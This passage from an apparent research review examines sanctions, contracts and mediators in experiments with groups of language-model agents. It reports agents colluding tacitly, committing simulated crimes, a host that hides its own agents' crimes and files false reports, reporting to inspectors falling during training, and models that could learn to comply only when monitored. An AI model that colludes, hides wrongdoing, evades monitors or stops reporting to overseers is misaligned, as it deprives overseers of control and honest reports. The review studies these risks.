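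*Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this approach. In each of 33,924 games, three copies of a prompted language model had to fund a shared target, and a rule determined which of them would be eliminated if they fell short. Changing only the rule shifted the average share of agents eliminated by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest of five rules for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe for four of the other six models.

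Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also ask whether sanctions are interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible. They offer an agenda rather than results, but other experiments suggest how to test most of these properties.

Rules should be **interpretable**, meaning that agents can tell which conduct leads to a sanction. A designer could test this by asking agents to predict the next sanction, or by comparing their behaviour when the rule is stated and when it is hidden. But a clear rule can be easier to exploit. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the rule named it as the one to lose, and 22% of the time when the rule didn't, with identical payoffs. Hiding the rule helped less over three rounds, because agents worked it out from earlier eliminations. The remedy is probably to state which conduct is sanctioned without naming a victim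 in advance.

The penalty should be **proportional** to the harm done and to how often the agent has done it. Backfire's penalty is not, because it removes an agent for one mistaken report as readily as for a campaign of false ones. A severe penalty might still deter more abuse, and Backfire scored highest in several settings where prompts encouraged agents to abuse the system. A designer should therefore measure deterrence and wrongful penalties separately.

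To test whether a penalty is **reversible**, a designer can deliberately penalise an innocent agent and measure how long it takes to recover. All five of Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms fail this test if the penalty is removal. Reliability can recover, but under EscRepVote with k = 3, a new agent needs 6 accurate reports to make up for one false report, 18 for two and 36 for three. As with Harré's rising penalties, making old mistakes count less over time would help repeat offenders as well as honest agents, so the test should include both.

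Legitimacy is harder to test because rewards don't measure it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think people should have a say in the values built into these institutions for as long as they bear the consequences.

The whole agenda could require too many runs to be feasible, as they acknowledge. Varying six features with three options each gives 729 combinations, and running each one 20 times would take 14,580 runs. Chen proposes testing the particular system that someone plans to deploy, and repeating the test whenever the model or the rule changes. Starting from that system and changing one feature at a time would take 13 combinations, or 260 runs.

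However, this shortcut can miss dangerous combinations. In Claude groups with group-first leaders, disclosure alone raised earnings by 9.1%, and the scripted free-rider alone lowered them by 2.6%, which was not statistically significant. Together, they lowered earnings by 11%. A designer should also test the combinations most likely to interact, starting by testing each safeguard against an agent that tries to get around it.

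## Do the findings hold for language models and people?

Most experiments so far used small agents that change their behaviour only after their rewards change, whereas language models and people can read a rule, work out what it implies and change their behaviour before the first sanction.

Most studies of language models test only how a trained model responds to a rule in its prompt, not what a model learns when it trains under a rule.

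### Why reasoning models free-ride

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent joined either an institution with sanctions or one without, received 20 tokens, and chose how many to contribute. The game multiplied each institution's contributions by 1.6 and split them equally among its members. Members of the institution with sanctions could then spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

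If all seven agents join the same institution, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it. Yet each agent earns 12 more tokens per round if everyone contributes everything than if nobody contributes. In the table, an agent is a free-rider in any round when it contributes five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctions |
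|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The o1 and o3-mini models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The prompts gave the models no goal, so each had to choose one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that groups that failed to cooperate tended to reason about maximising their own payoff, while successful groups reasoned more about the group. A model that reasons only about its own return from a contributed token will keep the token. This maximises its payoff in a single round but doesn't account for how other agents might respond later.

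More reasoning didn't always reduce contributions, however, as o3-mini contributed more at higher effort. Its high-effort groups still earned 37 tokens per agent per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment therefore probably cost them more than they gained by contributing.

These models are now old, and the gap between reasoning and other models seems to have narrowed. In *CoopEval*, recent models nearly always defected in one-round dilemmas, with or without reasoning switched on. *CoopEval* speculates that this is because companies now train both kinds of model on text written by reasoning models. The study also told every model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was following instructions.

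Small selfish learners usually learn to defect in such games too, but they do so by trial and error. A language model that defects because it has calculated the payoffs may start cooperating as soon as a rule changes the payoffs.

### Contracts, mediators and reputations

*CoopEval* tested this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. Under repetition, the same partners had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, models changed partners each round and saw what their new partner had done in up to three recent rounds. A longer version also showed what the partner's own partners had done before.

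For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the group voted on the proposals. A mediator acted for every player that delegated to it and could base its choice on which players had delegated. A contract transferred payoffs between players according to their actions and took effect only if every player accepted it.

The researchers ran every match-up three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

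| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, longer history** | 0.23 | Not tested |
| **Reputation** | 0.32 | Not tested |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, repetition, mediation, contracts and the longer version of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. Tewolde, *CoopEval*'s lead author, suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the scores differ because some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoff of each action, and a mediator reduces the decision to whether to delegate. With reputation, the model has to work out what a partner's past behaviour means and how others will interpret its own. Tewolde also stresses that the benchmark tested one or two versions of each mechanism, so a different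 version of reputation might do much better.

Reputation may have worked poorly for the language models because they saw raw histories and had no shared norm for judging them. The Q-learners in Chiva Gil's experiment, which cooperated under stern judging, saw a simple good or bad label that a central system had assigned by a fixed norm. The language models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected, and a later partner could easily mistake such a refusal to cooperate for exploitation. Giving the models stern-judging labels instead of histories would help test this explanation.

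In the Prisoner's Dilemma, language models with a reputation system cooperated more when another round was less likely, although reputation should work better when agents expect more future rounds. This second clash is harder to explain than the first. The models also cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds, so long histories may confuse them. Either way, the patience threshold that applies to small learners predicts these models' behavior poorly.

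The last column of the table shows the results of simulated selection. Models that earn more become more common over 1,000 steps, as they might if users switched to better-performing agents. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation. No model learned anything in the simulation, so it is weak evidence of what training would do.

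Contracts can also benefit some models more than others, even when the average score is high. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. A capable model may keep much of the gain, like the single proposer in the contracts that Christoffersen and colleagues analysed.

### A market where contracts did badly

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested similar mechanisms in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods but gained utility only from consuming the other two, so they had to barter. An agent that received an offer could take the goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers introduced as many as 16 scripted agents that always cheated.

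| Mechanism | Total utility per honest agent |
|---|---|
| **Mediator that guarantees trades** | 1,556 |
| **Choosing trading partners** | 1,352 |
| **Regulator with escalating fines** | 1,288 |
| **Communication only** | 1,209 |
| **Contracts** | 1,130 |
| **Public reputation scores** | 1,105 |
| **Court that hears complaints** | 852 |
| **Costly sanctions** | 685 |

The mediator carried out a trade only if both sides delivered, and it charged nothing. The contracts were much weaker than those in *CoopEval* because agents had to negotiate a separate one for each trade and could break it by paying a penalty of 6. Agents broke 21% of the contracts that fell due, and completed fewer than a quarter as many trades as they did with communication alone. Since "contract" can mean either an automatic change to the payoffs or a promise with a penalty for breach, results for one kind are only weak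 evidence about the other.

Under costly sanctions, an agent could give up 1 unit of utility to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to agents leaving punishment to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because if no agent had punished another, they should have earned about as much as agents with communication alone. Agents under costly sanctions earned 43% less, and the gap was already large in the first 50 rounds, before any scripted cheats had arrived. Either the agents punished each other wastefully or the option to punish distracted them from trading.

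The ranking comes from a single run of each mechanism, so it is uncertain. In a later test, the researchers replaced the scripted cheats with language models told to sabotage the market, yet in one version honest agents earned 14% more than before. The mediator's 15% lead over partner choice could therefore be partly luck. Its lead over costly sanctions is much larger and fits the results for small learners, which seldom punish at their own expense unless someone rewards them for it.

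### Escalating penalties against collusion

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup in which the agents did not bear the cost of punishing. Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. They could collude without communicating by each specialising in a different product, which gave each firm a near-monopoly.

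The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the prompt banned collusion, and one with automatic penalties. In the third, a program measured how far each firm had specialised and how concentrated sales were. It first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, and could finally suspend the firm. A firm could regain good standing by diversifying for several rounds. In each round, each firm read its own status, the other firm's status and how to recover.

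The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in matching and mixed pairs, with 90 runs per condition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average collusion, from 0 to 4** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban did little to reduce collusion, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. The penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings. This agrees with the expected-fine calculation for small learners.

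But penalties didn't deter collusion entirely. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued nearly five fines per run. It also penalised firms for specialisation and concentration, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. A pair of firms could have satisfied both by making equal amounts of each product while still restricting total output to keep prices high. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines may account for some of that, so it is unclear how much customers gained.

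### An offender that sanctions didn't change

Penalties had much less effect in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026). The study rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where language models had earlier become violent. Ten agents running on Grok could work, trade, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings.

In one set of experiments, each condition had five runs of three simulated days. Agents committed 191 crimes across the five runs without enforcement. When the town penalized proven crimes, they committed 267 if the proof came from witnesses and 260 if it came from a signed record of every action. They committed none when the system blocked the four harmful actions.

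This was a weak test of sanctions because agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. The researchers then let agents report from anywhere and ran each condition for two days.

| | Witnesses | Signed record |
|---|---|---|
| **Crimes in five runs** | 154 | 118 |
| **Share reported** | 32% | 33% |
| **Share of reports proven** | 42% | 92% |

Agents could still expect to gain more influence from intimidation than they lost. Each act gained an agent 80 points, and a proven report took away 210. With one crime in three reported, the expected penalty was about 69 points even if every report was proven. Victims and witnesses would have had to report at least 38% of crimes to remove the expected gain, or 78% if they had to rely on witness evidence.

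However, raising the penalty might not have stopped the main offender. A single agent, whose profile asked it to create productive conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. It typically committed its next crime within a simulated hour. In its written reasoning, it treated being reported as more of the conflict its profile told it to seek. The other nine agents did commit fewer crimes with the signed record, 11 compared with 28. But their prompts also told them that proof was certain, and knowing this may have deterred them more than the sanctions did.

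A small learner would eventually respond to a large enough penalty, because the penalty enters the reward that trains it. A prompted model responds only if its instructions or its own judgement give it a reason to avoid the penalty. The firms in the Cournot study had instructions to maximise profit, and fines reduced their profit. The main offender in the town had a different goal. Before relying on fines, a designer therefore needs to know what goals developers have given the other agents.

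Blocking the harmful actions avoids this problem, much as closing the extra road does in Oesterle's traffic example. But the list of blocked actions has to be complete. In one run with a quota for each type of crime, agents used up their quota for intimidation and switched to punching. Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure what honest agents might lose when a system blocks actions that have legitimate uses.

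### When the enforcer cheats

A rule that blocks actions or proves crimes still depends on whoever runs it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the platform. When the researchers had the host cheat, it allowed its own agents' crimes, deleted them from the log, and filed false reports against the other organisations' agents.

In the alternative, each organisation kept a copy of the record and ran its own checks, so the record had no host. An action took effect only if both of the other organisations accepted it, and the accused's organisation had no say in whether a report was proven.

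| | Honest host | Cheating host | Shared record, one organisation cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Crimes** | 0 | 71 | 0 |
| **False reports upheld** | None filed | 55 of 55 | 0 of 55 |

These outcomes follow from how the two systems work, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. The outcomes show that the software worked as designed against one cheating organisation, but not whether it would withstand two organisations working together or an attack on the protocol itself. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol and all three designed its rules, but they published their plans in advance and reported every run.

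The agents' behaviour was less predictable. The researchers expected the victims to retaliate, or to stop reporting crimes once their complaints had failed. Instead, agents of the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. The host upheld none, and no agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation. Members of Baltaji and Varshney's groups, by contrast, soon adapted when they could see that payments influenced their leader. The difference may be that copying a successful payment is easier than detecting a hidden fraud.

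### What a model learns from group rewards

All of these models had finished training before researchers introduced the rule. *Avalon-M1* tracked a model during training. The company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work in teams, in which a chief executive agent could hire up to eight specialists. Copies of the same model played every role, and all learned from the team's total reward. The training covered 147 environments, and the researchers then tested ten checkpoints on social dilemmas that were not among them.

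The experiment therefore shows how training on group rewards affects cooperation elsewhere, but not what a model learns under a sanction or contract, because the training included neither.

In the commons test, agents fished from a shared stock and knew the sustainable quota. At every checkpoint, they asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the quota, and the stock never collapsed. No agent reported another, although they all could. Small learners often exhaust a shared resource, but they are not told the quota. Teams of prompted models also used up their orchards in *OpenSocialJax*, where the rules were hidden. Knowing the quota may have mattered more than training in the commons test, since requests were already close to it at the first checkpoint.

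In the self-sacrifice test, eight crew members shared a limited supply of air, and two had to leave and die so that the other six could survive. Early in training, agents often left when it was no longer necessary. Needless deaths averaged 0.73 per run at step 50, but only 0.03 to 0.30 from step 150 onwards. The average number of survivors rose from 5.23 to 5.60, close to the maximum of six.

At step 200, the average number of survivors fell to 5.10. In two of the 30 runs, the crew drew lots, most of those chosen refused to go, nobody else volunteered, and everyone died. These two disasters explain the fall, since an average of about 5.5 agents survived in the other 28 runs. They are limited evidence of a trend, because the 300 runs included no other disasters and two random disasters would fall at the same checkpoint about 10% of the time. The lottery was not binding, though, so an enforceable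 agreement might have prevented both.

The clearest change came in a stag hunt that required six of eight agents to cooperate. The share of agents choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the share of hunts that succeeded fell from nearly all to about half. The agents wrote more often about the safety of the guaranteed reward and the risk that others wouldn't cooperate, but they didn't describe their choices in more selfish terms. Small learners get stuck on the same coordination problem, and training on group rewards didn't remove it.

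The public goods results also agree with those for small learners, since cooperation lasted only with punishment. Without punishment, contributions collapsed at step 150 but recovered to about 51% by step 200, almost the same level as at step 50. A designer who tested only the first and last checkpoints would have missed the collapse.

Training may also have weakened the reporting that many rules depend on. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, none ever did, but the share of runs with a report to an inspector fell from 100% at step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onwards. In a scenario about a cyberattack, the share of runs with a report fell from 77% to zero. In a third, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell but later recovered. *Avalon-M1* suggests that training never rewarded agents for reporting to outsiders. The study had no comparison model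 trained on individual rewards, so the decline might have come from the training tasks rather than from sharing rewards.

### Training on institutional feedback

To find out what a model learns under a rule, researchers would have to include the rule in its training. *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety* (2026), a companion to the Cournot study, proposes a method for this called reinforcement learning through institutional feedback.

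1. The designer specifies how the institution monitors agents, how it decides whether they have broken a rule, and what sanctions follow.
2. A population of agents interacts under the institution many times, with sanctions that make compliance worthwhile.
3. A new model trains by imitating the compliant behaviour. It also receives information about the institution, so that it can learn to adapt to different rules.

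Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggest training a model directly on its profit minus its penalties. That would be ordinary reinforcement learning under a sanction, as in most of the experiments with small agents.

Nobody seems to have published a test of the proposal. The Cournot study leaves that test to future work, and its penalties affected the firms only through their prompts.

A model trained to imitate the runs that a monitor accepts would also learn the collusion that the monitor misses. Suppose half of the recorded runs involve collusion, and the monitor catches 80% of these but wrongly rejects 10% of the honest runs. Of every 100 runs, it would accept 45 honest ones and 10 collusive ones, so about 18% of the training examples would show collusion. A model told which institution applies might learn to comply only when monitored, so a test should include unmonitored situations.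 The test should also compare imitation with direct training on penalties, since a model trained by imitation is never penalized for breaking a rule.

### A trained planner and human groups

Planners trained by reinforcement learning can work for both people and simulated agents. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained a planner to manage a shared pool of money for groups of four people (*Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2024, later published in *Nature Communications*).

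In each round, the planner divided money from the pool among the players. Each player chose how much to keep and how much to return, and returned money grew before the next round. Players earned a real bonus based on what they kept. If they returned too little, the pool ran out and the game ended. They couldn't communicate, punish each other or make agreements.

The researchers first recorded several hundred games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained the planner on these virtual players, using the total amount the players kept as its reward. Finally, 160 new groups of people each played 40 rounds under one of four ways of dividing the money.

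| Rule for dividing the pool | Groups whose pool lasted | Groups that kept all four players |
|---|---|---|
| **Equally** | 5% | 5% |
| **Half equally, half by past returns** | 30% | 30% |
| **In proportion to past returns** | 60% | 0% |
| **Trained planner** | 65% | 36% or 55% |

The last figure is uncertain because the paper gives 55% as a share of the groups whose pool lasted, but the number of groups fits 55% of all groups better.

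Dividing the pool equally encouraged free-riding. Dividing it in proportion to past returns permanently excluded anyone who returned nothing. The trained planner gave less to players who had kept too much, but usually let them back in soon afterwards. It also became more generous when the pool was large. Under the planner, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with just under 0.4.

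This closely matches what Oin and colleagues found in simulated networks. In both studies, the planner rewarded contributors without permanently excluding the others, and the researchers could turn its policy into a simple rule that worked about as well. People also preferred the simple rule to the trained planner, a consideration that doesn't apply to small learners.

The virtual players did not keep learning while the planner trained, but their behaviour closely matched that of the new human groups. This is encouraging for planners trained on models of people. However, the match may not hold if people play for much longer, have more money at stake, or know that the planner was trained on imitations of them and try to exploit this.

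People may also rely on different sanctions from language models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their public goods game on a human experiment in which people contributed an average of 18.3 tokens and punished each other more often than they gave rewards. Llama-3.3-70B contributed almost the same amount but punished only about once for every 17 rewards it gave. A rule that depends on participants' willingness to punish may therefore work for people but fail for a model that contributes about as much.
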